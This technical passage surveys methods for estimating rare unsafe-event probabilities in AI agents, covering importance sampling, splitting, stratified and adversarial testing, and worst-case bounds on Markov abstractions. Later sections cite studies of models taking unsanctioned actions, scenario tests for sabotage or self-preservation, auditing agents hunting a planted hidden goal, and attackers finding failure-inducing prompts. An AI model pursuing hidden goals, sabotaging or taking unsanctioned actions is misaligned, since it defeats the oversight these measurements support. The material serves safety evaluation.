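DFTRES's estimates were too low by a factor of seven to ten, and none of its intervals came near the true value. On two similar queries about the same queue, its estimates matched the true values to two digits. Those queries counted only runs in which the queue reached six before emptying, whereas this one also counted runs in which it emptied and refilled first. Those additional runs may explain the error, but Andriushchenko and colleagues don't give a cause. Nothing in the output would have distinguished the bad estimates from the good ones if the true value had been unknown.

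### Mixtures, and a condition that makes the interval valid

A common safeguard is to draw a share λ of the runs from the unaltered network and the rest from the proposal. Every weight is then P(τ) divided by at least λ × P(τ), so it can't exceed 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, called defensive sampling, to estimate very small error rates in language models.

With a λ of 0.1, wrong-ring dinners become possible again even under the exact tilting formula, so the estimate is unbiased, but they occur only once in 500,000 runs. About 70 of 700 runs would be ordinary, and by the rule of three, 70 clean runs show only that the unsafe probability is below about 4.3%. We would need 150,000 ordinary runs to show that unknown routes have a total probability below 2 × 10^−5, as many as without importance sampling. The method reduces only the number of runs needed to measure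 known routes.

If the engineer suspects several routes, they can mix several proposals, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls umbrella sampling. Suppose they add a second proposal that lights the wrong ring with probability 0.5, and draw half the runs from each proposal. About 235 runs are then enough to estimate the full 2.8 × 10^−5 with a standard error of 10%, but someone must first think of the wrong ring as a possible route.

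The weights should average 1 over all runs, safe and unsafe, which provides a partial check. This can expose programming mistakes and very uneven proposals, but the wrong-ring dinners account for only 0.00002 of that average. Comparing estimates from proposals that start from different abstractions is more useful. If the estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, all the proposals may be missing the same route.

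A stronger safeguard can come from proving that the abstraction meets the conditions in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad, 2024), under which it yields a proposal with a genuine confidence interval. Every unsafe state of the real system must correspond to an unsafe abstract state. At every other state from which failure is possible, the abstraction's risk must be at least its average risk over the system's next states. The proposal multiplies each step's probability by the ratio of the abstraction's risk after the step to its risk before it, and sends any leftover probability to a safe end state.

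Under these conditions, every unsafe run has the same weight, Q(B), and the estimate is Q(B) times the share of runs that end unsafe. Because the weights are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid confidence interval. Barbot and colleagues point out that without such a bound, the interval is only "indicative". If the abstraction overstates the risk tenfold, one run in ten ends unsafe, and about 900 runs give a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

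The conditions also imply that Q(B) is at least as large as P(B), so they rule out abstractions that understate the overall risk. In the example, the situation with the wrong ring lit has an abstract risk of zero but leads to a fire, which violates the second condition. But an engineer can't show by sampling that the condition holds everywhere, because it might fail only in a situation that occurs once in 50,000 dinners. Barbot and colleagues can prove that it holds because they work with chains that have a formal description. A neural network's weights also describe it completely, but nobody can list its states and check them one by one.

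### Tuning the proposal

The cross-entropy method improves a proposal by refitting it to the failures it has already produced. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards start with a few adjustable parameters, such as a multiplier for each type of transition. They run the altered system, keep the runs that fail, weight them, choose new parameters that make those runs as likely as possible, and repeat. This minimises the KL divergence between the ideal proposal and the adjustable one. Since the ideal proposal contains only unsafe runs, the divergence is an average over those runs alone, and safe behaviour can't dominate it as it does a fidelity score.

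One of their models was a chemical system with about 10^15 states and only three parameters. With random parameters, the first failing run appeared within ten batches of 1,000 simulations, and 20 more batches were enough to tune the parameters. The variance appeared to be about ten million times smaller than with ordinary sampling. On a repair model with 40,320 states, where PRISM could calculate the true probability, their long-term average was 1.7% too low.

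The method needs some failing runs to start from, and an abstraction-based proposal is a natural source of them. But the method can also make an unknown route even less likely. If a type of transition doesn't occur in any failing run of a batch, Jégourel and colleagues halve its parameter instead of setting it to zero. After 20 batches without the wrong ring, that parameter would be about a millionth of its starting value. They also warn that the variance calculated from the sample can be a very poor estimate of the true variance. In the chemical model, the first parameters seemed to give a very low variance, but later batches showed that this was wrong.

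Path-ZVA needs no initial failures because it uses the structure of the chain. Reijsbergen and colleagues assign each transition an order of rarity, find the shortest paths to failure in terms of rare transitions, and use these paths to approximate v. They prove that the relative error stays bounded as the rare transitions become rarer. For a network that can only run forward, the paths would have to come from the abstraction. This could work well when the abstraction's list of transitions is more reliable than its estimates of their probabilities. But the paths will omit any transition that the abstraction lacks, and Reijsbergen and colleagues warn that reducing a state space by ignoring unlikely behaviour can discard the events of interest.

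These weights require an exact probability for each step. Sometimes the engineer has only a range, for instance because they can't see a closed model's token probabilities and had to estimate the step by repeated sampling. The system is then an interval Markov chain, whose transition probabilities lie in known intervals. Jegourel, Wang and Sun studied importance sampling for such chains in 2018. In the three-mistake example, if each probability lies between 0.015 and 0.025, the weight of an unsafe run lies between 0.000027 and 0.000125. The estimate of P(B) then ranges from 3.4 × 10^−6 to 1.6 × 10^−5, a factor of 4.6, before any sampling error. More importance-sampling runs can't narrow that range, because it depends on how accurately the engineer knows the step probabilities.

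### Restarting from promising situations

Importance splitting leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. It divides the path to failure into levels, runs the system until some runs reach the first level, copies their states, and continues from the copies to the next level. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the fractions of runs that reach each level from the one before. In *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015), Jegourel, Legay and colleagues explain this with a neutron passing through a shield. The neutron is unlikely to get through the whole shield, but much more likely to get through each additional centimetre.

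In the stove example, each of the three mistakes could be a level with a pass rate of 0.02. Jegourel and colleagues' formula for the confidence interval implies that a standard error of 10% takes about 14,700 simulations per level, or 44,100 in all. This is far more than the 700 runs needed with a good proposal, but some of the simulations are short, and the engineer doesn't need to know the network's probabilities.

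Splitting therefore suits a network that can only run forward, if the engineer can save a situation and restart from it. For a household agent, this means saving the text so far and the exact state of the simulated house. The continuations must also involve some randomness, because a deterministic network in a deterministic environment would repeat the same ending from every copy.

The levels need a score that rises as failure becomes more likely, ideally one that ranks unfinished runs by their probability of failing. The abstraction's v can serve as this score, but if v is wrong about a situation, splitting copies too few of the runs that pass through it. In the example, the wrong ring has the lowest possible score. Still, because splitting doesn't alter the probabilities, 14,700 ordinary starts have about a 25% chance of including the wrong ring, compared with 1.4% for the 700 tilted runs.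 If the wrong ring appears, the estimate is too high; otherwise, the estimate stays near 8 × 10^−6.

Splitting also helps little when failures happen in very few steps, because there are no useful intermediate levels. For this reason, the splitting tools in the 2023 comparison fell back on ordinary sampling for two systems of failing components, while importance sampling did well.

Neural bridge sampling replaces the hard levels with a sequence of gradually changing distributions. The method, introduced in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), starts with a known distribution of simulated conditions, such as gusts of wind or the shape of a racetrack. It gradually puts more weight on conditions close to failure, and follows the gradient of a safety score to move the samples there. The ratio between neighbouring distributions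 gives one factor of the failure probability. A neural network maps the distributions onto a common shape, which increases their overlap and makes these ratios more accurate.

Sinha and colleagues compared their method, bridge sampling, with ordinary sampling and adaptive splitting, which chooses its levels as it goes, using 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. For a rocket landing with a failure probability of 2.3 × 10^−5, the typical relative errors were about 10% for bridge sampling, 18% for splitting and 105% for ordinary sampling. On a car-on-a-hill task with an irregular failure region, splitting did worse than ordinary sampling, with an error of 74% compared with 49%, while bridge sampling had an error of 31%.

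Sinha and colleagues also tested two neural controllers for a racing game. The average rewards were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the probabilities of a very bad race were about 2.5 × 10^−5 and 9.5 × 10^−6. Bridge sampling could separate the two controllers, but ordinary sampling could not. The game doesn't provide gradients, so they fitted a simpler model to supply them. An engineer who can only run a network forward could do the same. The method still assumes that the distribution of conditions is correct. It's also easier to apply to wind speeds than to the wording of a request, because wording can't change by small amounts.

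### Random inputs and random outputs

An unsafe rate of one in 100,000 can arise in two very different ways. One request in 100,000 might always lead to an unsafe answer, or every request might do so once in 100,000 attempts. In the first case, the engineer has to search the inputs, and in the second, altering the inputs achieves nothing. If D(c) is the probability of request c, then

P(B) = Σ D(c) × P(unsafe answer | c)

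and a method may deal with either factor or both.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input makes a small transformer output a particular token. The transformers had one, two or four layers and always output their most likely token, so only the input was random. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and shuffled English words. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model.

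Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One calculates which input tokens make the target more likely and samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that lead to the target only in combination. The other two methods don't need the model to produce the target at all. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal vector for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 inputs provide the equivalent of about 4.3 billion.

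Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The score depends only on the ratio, as a score for rare events should. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

Both importance-sampling methods scored better than quadratic logit decomposition, which scored better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. These scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because many raw estimates were zero, and before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output using the true probabilities of the other tokens, which an engineer testing a real agent wouldn't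 have.

The ranking may also not hold for harder events, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A method that doesn't search for inputs could in principle assign some probability to a failure nobody has seen. However, quadratic logit decomposition depends on its two parts being independent, and multiplying probabilities can give a very wrong answer when that assumption fails, as it did for the agent that ignores both reminders.

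*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, deals with both kinds of randomness. For each request in a sample, the researchers estimate the probability that the model's random output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest estimates to forecast the worst risk among many more requests. As an invented example, suppose the model's failure probability is at least 10^−6 on the riskiest 1% of requests in a test, and at least 10^−5 on the riskiest 0.1%. If the pattern continues, the model would fail about 1% of the time on the riskiest request in a million.

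Such a forecast needs far fewer requests than it covers, which is useful before a large release. But it assumes that the pattern in the sample extends to requests outside it. If an unusual phrase that is absent from the test causes a completely different kind of failure, the trend among ordinary requests contains no information about it. This problem is much like that of the wrong ring, except that the missing route is in the inputs.

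Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead fix a request and estimate how often the model's random answers are harmful. Their proposals are versions of the model steered towards harmful behaviour. They concentrate on harm that is clear only from a complete answer, which is closer to an unsafe trajectory than the single tokens of Wu and Hilton. To estimate P(B) for an agent in use, an engineer would have to combine such estimates over customers' requests, including the rare ones.

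### From answers to whole agent runs

Steering a model gets harder to correct for as runs get longer. Suppose a run includes 100 choices between two equally likely actions that have nothing to do with safety, such as which cupboard to open first. If steering changes the odds of each choice from 50:50 to 60:40, each choice multiplies the average squared weight by 1.042. After 100 choices the factor is about 59, and the three-mistake example needs about 47,000 runs instead of 700. After 1,000 choices the factor is about 5 × 10^17, which makes the estimate useless.

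An abstraction can help here in a way that general steering can't, because the tilting formula leaves a choice unchanged if all its outcomes have the same v. Only choices that affect the predicted risk contribute to the weight, so the cupboards would add nothing. For this purpose, the abstraction needs to separate the choices that affect the risk from those that don't, but its probabilities don't need to be accurate.

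Several methods avoid importance weights through forms of splitting. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model and periodically move their sampling budget to unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They judge this likelihood from the model's internal representations, and they report better efficiency and reliability than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to a model's internal activations.

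*SCARCE* (2026) studies conversations with several turns, which are closer to an agent's run. It estimates the probability per turn that a model violates a safety policy when a given fraction of its users are adversarial. Its method learns from data to recognise situations close to failure, using the hidden states of a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, instead of a handwritten score.

The probability of a violation per turn does not determine the probability that a whole run contains one, because violations may cluster in the same few conversations. Splitting is also harder to apply to agents that use tools, because it has to restart them from saved states. An engineer can copy a simulated kitchen, but not a web service that has already accepted a payment or the person on the other end of an email. For such agents, the estimate will depend on a simulated environment and will miss any route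 to failure that exists only in the real one.

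## What do stratified and adversarial test sets add?

Importance sampling and splitting correct for how they choose runs, so they still estimate P(B). An engineer can also choose test cases because they matter most, or because a search algorithm points to a possible problem. Stratified testing divides the cases into groups, called strata, and scores each group separately. Adversarial testing searches for cases where the abstraction disagrees with the network, or where the network itself fails. Both can find errors that don't show up in an average, but neither is good at showing that no others remain.

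### One score per group

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is critical, for instance because a child is in the kitchen, and the rest are routine. The abstraction predicts the network's behaviour almost perfectly in routine cases but badly in critical ones.

| Group | Share of cases | Agreement with the network | Disagreements per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.9% | 99.95% | 500 |
| Critical | 0.1% | 40% | 600 |
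| All | 100% | 99.89% | 1,100 |

The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by their shares: 0.999 × 0.9995 + 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.9989. The abstraction does worse in critical cases than a coin toss between two labels, but perfect agreement there would raise the overall score by only 0.06 percentage points. A random test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no critical cases.

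With separate scores, the engineer can also recalculate overall agreement without new tests when the mix of cases changes, as long as agreement within each group stays the same. For example, if critical cases became ten times as common, overall agreement would fall to 99.35%.

Simulations of aircraft collision-warning systems show how much results can vary between groups. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results for TCAS, the system then in use, and its successor, ACAS X. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a set of about 75 million simulated encounters, this happened 0.036% of the time with ACAS X, which was 17% less often than with TCAS. In a much harder set of 100,000 encounters, it happened 1.9% of the time, which was 54% less often. The hard set produced almost 1,900 near-collisions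 to study, compared with about 1,000 from a third set of six million encounters. Any single figure for the improvement would depend on how the sets were mixed.

### Dividing up the tests

The overall score is most accurate when the number of tests for each group is proportional to its share of cases multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For a group with agreement a, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)), so the engineer needs a rough estimate of a from a small pilot test. The table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 tests in the example above, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

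| Division of the tests | Critical cases tested | Margin for the critical group | Margin for the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10 | 30 | 0.065 |
| Best for the overall score | about 215 | 6.5 | 0.045 |
| Half to each group | 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.062 |

Giving half the tests to the critical group makes that group's score about 20 times as precise as random testing does, without making the overall score less precise. There is little reason not to do this when someone can recognise critical cases in advance.

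Stratifying helps much less with an upper limit on P(B), because the rule of three applies within each group. Suppose P(B) must stay below 10^−5 and each group may contribute half of that. The critical group needs 600 clean runs, since 3/600 × 0.001 is 5 × 10^−6. The routine group needs about 600,000, which is twice what plain random testing would take for both groups together. The engineer saves runs only if there is an independent reason why routine runs can't end unsafe. For example, if the stove has no power in any routine case, 300 clean runs of the critical group are enough to meet the 10^−5 limit.

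### Groups that can't show a lost distinction

Grouping test cases by the abstraction's own states is a useful way to check its transition probabilities, but it can't reliably reveal a distinction that the abstraction has erased, because the cases on both sides are in the same group. In the earlier example, the state "off" includes dinners with the wrong ring lit as well as all the dinners that have ended safely. Only about one dinner in 50,000 in that state has the wrong ring lit, so 5,000 tests of the state would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

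The same limitation applies to coverage, the share of a model's states or transitions that a set of tests has visited. *DeepCruiser* (Du et al.) defines five coverage measures for a speech recogniser, two for abstract states and three for transitions. It reports that a finer abstraction was better at telling different test sequences apart. With a coarse abstraction, a set of tests can reach full coverage without visiting the dangerous situation inside a state.

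The groups therefore have to come from information that the abstraction didn't use, such as incident reports, the wording of the safety requirement, or conditions in the environment. Experiments can show which conditions matter. *Propensity Inference*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, varied 12 features of a language model's environment and used a statistical model to estimate how much each one affects the language model's tendency to take unsanctioned actions. A feature with a large effect is a good candidate for a stratum, even if the abstraction leaves it out.

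### Searching for disagreements

An algorithm can also search for cases where an abstraction is wrong. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a deterministic automaton from membership and equivalence queries. L* uses a membership query to get the label of one string, which the network can provide. It uses an equivalence query to find out whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if it doesn't, to get a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

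Nobody can answer the equivalence query exactly for a typical network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton. They build it by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and then explore the two automata in parallel. Any conflict between the automata shows that at least one doesn't match the network.

For example, two prefixes may lead to the same region of hidden states but to different states of the proposed automaton. The proposed automaton then gives the two prefixes different labels when some ending is added to both, whereas the region-based automaton must give them the same label. The algorithm runs the network on both complete strings. If the proposed automaton is wrong about either one, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the automaton. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the algorithm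 splits it. Each split after the first adds just one region and is based on an actual pair of strings.

This search is useful for rare behaviour mainly because it doesn't depend on how often a string occurs in the data. Weiss and colleagues compared it with random sampling for counterexamples on two networks that recognise balanced parentheses among 26 letters. After up to 400 seconds, the automata from the search agreed with both networks on 99.98% of about 44,600 training strings. Those from random sampling agreed on 87.12% and 94.19%, and tracked nesting only two or three levels deep. Random sampling does badly because a random string of 16 symbols has a probability of about 7 × 10^−24 of being eight nested pairs.

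Even the better automata followed the language only to a depth of eight, although the training strings went to eleven. Their fidelity was still 99.98% because this affected so few of the training strings.

The search also found mistakes in the networks themselves. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search produced seven counterexamples, each within nine seconds. None was a valid address, but the network accepted three, including "25.net". Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds. But the search did not lead to a good abstraction of this network, as the last automaton it produced had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training set.

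Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper on verifying recurrent networks uses a similar disagreement to test the network instead. They make small changes to a string that don't change the extracted automaton's label, then check whether the network's label changes. If it does, the network has made a mistake only if the automaton is right, so in a safety test someone has to check each disagreement to find out which model is wrong.

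If the search ends without a conflict, the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues say explicitly that this does not guarantee equivalence to the network. Their method also compares yes-or-no labels, whereas a Markov abstraction can be wrong about a probability. Their 2019 paper on weighted automata extends queries and counterexamples to networks that output probabilities. For an agent, the restarts described earlier can expose a wrong probability with few runs. If the chain gives a situation a risk of 0.5% and the true risk is 50%, ten restarts have a 99% chance of producing at least two unsafe runs, which would be very unlikely at 0.5%.

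### Searching for the most likely failure

Another approach is to search for failures of the system and then check what the abstraction predicts for them. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed for collision avoidance, looks for the most probable path to a failure. The search controls the random events in a simulation, such as how the pilots manoeuvre, and receives a reward for each run:

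- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen event
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the run fails, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't

The miss distance is how close the aircraft came to each other, so even runs that end safely help guide the search. Since the logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole path, they steer the search toward likely failures over far-fetched ones. ACAS X came as a compiled program with hidden internal states, so the algorithm chose only the random seed for each step and returned to a promising situation by replaying the seeds.

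In tests with two aircraft, Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting situations, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near-collision from 18 of the situations. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary sampling found none. They note that a failed search could mean either that no near-collision is possible from that start or that the algorithm missed it. In tests with three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received conflicting messages and the same advice, and so gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

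The 18% is the success rate of the search and is a poor measure of the risk in flight. With ordinary sampling from the same model of encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% of cases. The search may also miss the most important kind of failure, because it looks for the single most probable path. Suppose that one route to a fire consists of a single path with probability 10^−6, while another consists of 10,000 paths with a probability of 10^−8 each. The search would return the first, although the second is 100 times as likely overall.

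*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less effort. A different extension, from Lee and colleagues, is more relevant to checking an abstraction. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. A search for near-collisions under TCAS but not under ACAS X found 39.

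An engineer could use the network as one system and the abstraction as the other. The search would look for runs that end unsafely even though the abstraction's estimated risk stays low, such as the dinner with the wrong ring lit. It would still need a measure like the miss distance, perhaps the temperature of the pan, to show whether it was getting closer to such a run.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

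Many failures have no such measure of closeness, and rare ones provide too few examples to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random exploration. They tested it on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, where failure meant falling over. The failure-search figures below are for the median agent, and the risk estimates are for one agent of each type.

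| Simulated runs needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, with ordinary sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with ordinary sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in finding a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The estimates had to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs, and testing it properly with ordinary sampling would have taken more.

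To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling, scaling each starting condition's original probability by the square root of its predicted risk. If one start is predicted to be 100 times as risky as another, its probability relative to the other rises tenfold. The square root minimises the estimate's variance because the engineer controls only the start, and the rest of the run remains random.

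Estimating a failure rate is harder than finding a failure because the sample has to include every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues could confirm that their method estimated the rate reasonably well because they also ran the agents 5 million times in the driving simulator and 20 million times in the humanoid simulator. Nobody would have comparable figures for checking an estimate of a real agent's failure rate.

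The method also assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible when the failure is a loss of balance, but less so when the failure requires skill. In the AISI tests described earlier, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action, so a predictor trained on those five would have had no failures to learn from.

### Automated search in language models

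Adaptive stress testing (2015) and the failure predictor (2018) came before language-model agents and relied on fast simulators. More recent work searches over text instead. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another show a chosen behaviour. The investigator first learns to work backwards from answers to prompts, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that make the behaviour more likely.

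If the behaviour is very rare, almost every prompt earns no reward, so the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addresses this with its propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers match a plain-language description. According to a Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the bound uses answers from a separate proposal model to give the investigator a smoother reward. According to the lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators write realistic prompts for open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

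A standard inequality, Jensen's, shows how a bound of this kind can work. Suppose that every answer from the proposal model shows the behaviour. Then, for a given prompt,

ln(probability of the behaviour) ≥ average of ln(p(y)/g(y))

where p(y) and g(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the original and proposal models, and the average is over the proposal's answers. If the average is −14, the original model shows the behaviour with a probability of at least e^−14, or about 8 × 10^−7. An investigator can improve the bound from −20 to −14 and learn from it, even if the original model never shows the behaviour in testing.

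This bound handles long answers better than importance weights do. In the previous section, 100 irrelevant choices, each altered from 50:50 to 60:40, multiplied the number of runs needed by about 59. The same choices would lower this bound by a factor of about 7.5, and the bound would still be valid, apart from sampling error in the average.

A lower bound can prove that an abstraction understates a risk. If the abstraction gives the same prompt a risk of 10^−8, that estimate is too low by a factor of at least 80. But a low bound doesn't prove that the behaviour is rare, because the proposal may have missed the usual way it happens. The bound also applies to only one prompt, so to get a lower bound on P(B), the engineer has to multiply it by the probability that a customer sends that prompt, which may be extremely small or unknown.

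Researchers can measure how often a search fails by testing it on models with a known problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator that looks for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Suppose an engineer thinks a new model has a 50% chance of having a hidden goal. If these success rates apply and the investigators never report a goal that isn't there, one failed attempt lowers the chance to 47%, and a failed combined search lowers it to 37%. A hidden goal that nobody planted might be easier or harder to find.

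### Rates on chosen inputs

Automated searches often report a percentage too. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios to test for behaviours such as sabotage or self-preservation. Its elicitation rate is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. This rate can be used to compare models on the same scenarios, but it depends on how the tool chooses those scenarios. Anthropic says the aim of a related set of simulated tests is to understand the most concerning actions a model might take, not how likely the opportunities for them are in the real world.

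The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* can forecast deployment risk because it starts with a representative sample of the requests the model will receive. Prompts found by a search don't represent actual use unless the engineer knows how to weight them.

Selection can also inflate the measured failure rate of the chosen cases. Suppose an engineer runs an agent ten times in each of 1,000 situations, and the true failure rate is 1% in all of them. By chance, about four situations will have at least two failures, so their failure rate will seem to be 20% or more. Rerunning those situations with fresh samples would correct this. Järviniemi and colleagues explicitly guarded against this kind of circular analysis, which uses the same data to select cases and to measure them.

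### When an adversary chooses the inputs

How often ordinary customers write an input is a reasonable guide to the risk of accidental failures, but an attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can send it every time. Suppose an agent fails in one ordinary run in a million, and one user in 10,000 is an attacker whose prompt causes a failure 20% of the time. The unsafe rate is then about 2.1 × 10^−5, and attackers cause about 95% of the failures. An abstraction built from recorded runs of ordinary customers would miss nearly all of this risk.

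For such an agent, inputs found by search are the most relevant test. The search should also cover inputs that ordinary users would never produce, which Uesato and colleagues deliberately excluded. A failed search is somewhat stronger evidence of safety here than it is for accidents, since an attacker with the same tools and budget would probably have failed too. But attackers can keep searching after testing ends, and once one finds a prompt that works, others can copy it.

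## How can fidelity be defined for the worst case?

An average score depends on how often each input occurs, which an attacker can change. A worst-case definition of fidelity instead limits the disagreement between the abstraction and the network at every prefix in a stated set, however rarely the prefix occurs. Satisfying some of these definitions guarantees almost nothing about a rare event, and the definitions that guarantee more are much harder to satisfy.

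### A limit on the difference at each step

After any prefix, the network has some probability of moving next into each abstract state. The abstraction has its own row of probabilities for that step, which belongs to the state containing the prefix. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the two, over all prefixes that the network can produce. Then

|P(B) − Q(B)| ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^H

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound of this form by tracking the overlap of two distributions, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so it is at least 1 − d after one step. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d of the remaining overlap, which leaves at least (1 − d)^H after H steps. The two models' probabilities of B therefore differ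 by at most 1 − (1 − d)^H. Lobel and Parr work with the states of a decision process, but the argument also applies to whole trajectories if we treat each prefix as a state.

With a d of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.095. If the model checker computes a Q(B) of 10^−8, P(B) could still be 9.5%. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If the network enters the unsafe state with probability 0.001 at every step and the abstraction never does, Q(B) is zero and P(B) equals the bound. To show that P(B) is within one in a million of Q(B), d would have to be about 10^−8 at every prefix.

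This definition still has two advantages over an average. It applies to each possible request separately, so the bound holds for any mix of requests, including one chosen by an attacker. It also detects when the abstraction has discarded history that affects the agent's behavior. For the agent that ignores both reminders, the distance is 0.999 after the first ignored reminder, so the abstraction fails the test despite its excellent average scores.

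### A limit on the ratio at each step

For a rare event, it is better to limit the ratio of the probabilities. Let p(z) and q(z) be the network's and the abstraction's probabilities of moving next to state z, and suppose that at every prefix and for every z

exp(−h) ≤ p(z)/q(z) ≤ exp(h)

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its step probabilities, so the ratio for a trajectory of H steps lies between exp(−Hh) and exp(Hh). Adding up the trajectories in B preserves these limits:

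exp(−Hh) ≤ P(B)/Q(B) ≤ exp(Hh)

If h is 0.01 and there are 100 steps, the factor is 2.7. So if Q(B) is 10^−8, P(B) is at most 2.7 × 10^−8, however the engineer defines B.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the same kind of closeness for whole responses from a language model. They require the log probabilities that two models assign to a response to differ by at most a constant, for every prompt and response. They use this to measure the size of a class of models and don't propose it as a test of fidelity.

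If the network can make a transition that has probability zero in the abstraction, the ratio is infinite and no h is large enough. Smoothing can also violate the bound by giving positive probability to a transition that the network never makes. A safety claim needs only the upper bound, p(z) ≤ exp(h) × q(z), which implies P(B) ≤ exp(Hh) × Q(B). This one-sided bound allows the abstraction to include transitions that the network never makes, but not to omit any that it can make.

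Few prefixes would also be similar enough to merge. Two prefixes in the same abstract state share one row of the table, and the network's probabilities after each prefix must be within a factor of exp(h) of that row. The two sets of probabilities must therefore be within a factor of exp(2h) of each other for every possible next state, or about 2% when h is 0.01. A language model computes token probabilities by exponentiating scores, so a difference of 1 in a rare token's log probability changes its probability by a factor of 2.7.

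Estimating a transition probability of 10^−5 from recorded runs to within 1% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 3.8 billion visits to the state where the transition begins.

### States that behave almost alike

Probabilistic bisimulation is a standard definition of when two states of a Markov chain behave alike. It sorts states into groups so that any two states in a group have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group. Model checkers such as Storm use it to shrink models without changing the results of the check. But an arbitrarily small change in one probability can break the equivalence, so researchers have developed approximate versions.

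The best-known version allows a tolerance ε. It relates two states s and t if they have the same label and if, for every set of states A,

pr(s, A) ≤ pr(t, R(A)) + ε

and the same holds with s and t exchanged. Here pr(s, A) is the probability of moving from s into A in one step, and R(A) contains every state related to some state in A. The two states don't need the same successors, as long as their successors are themselves related.

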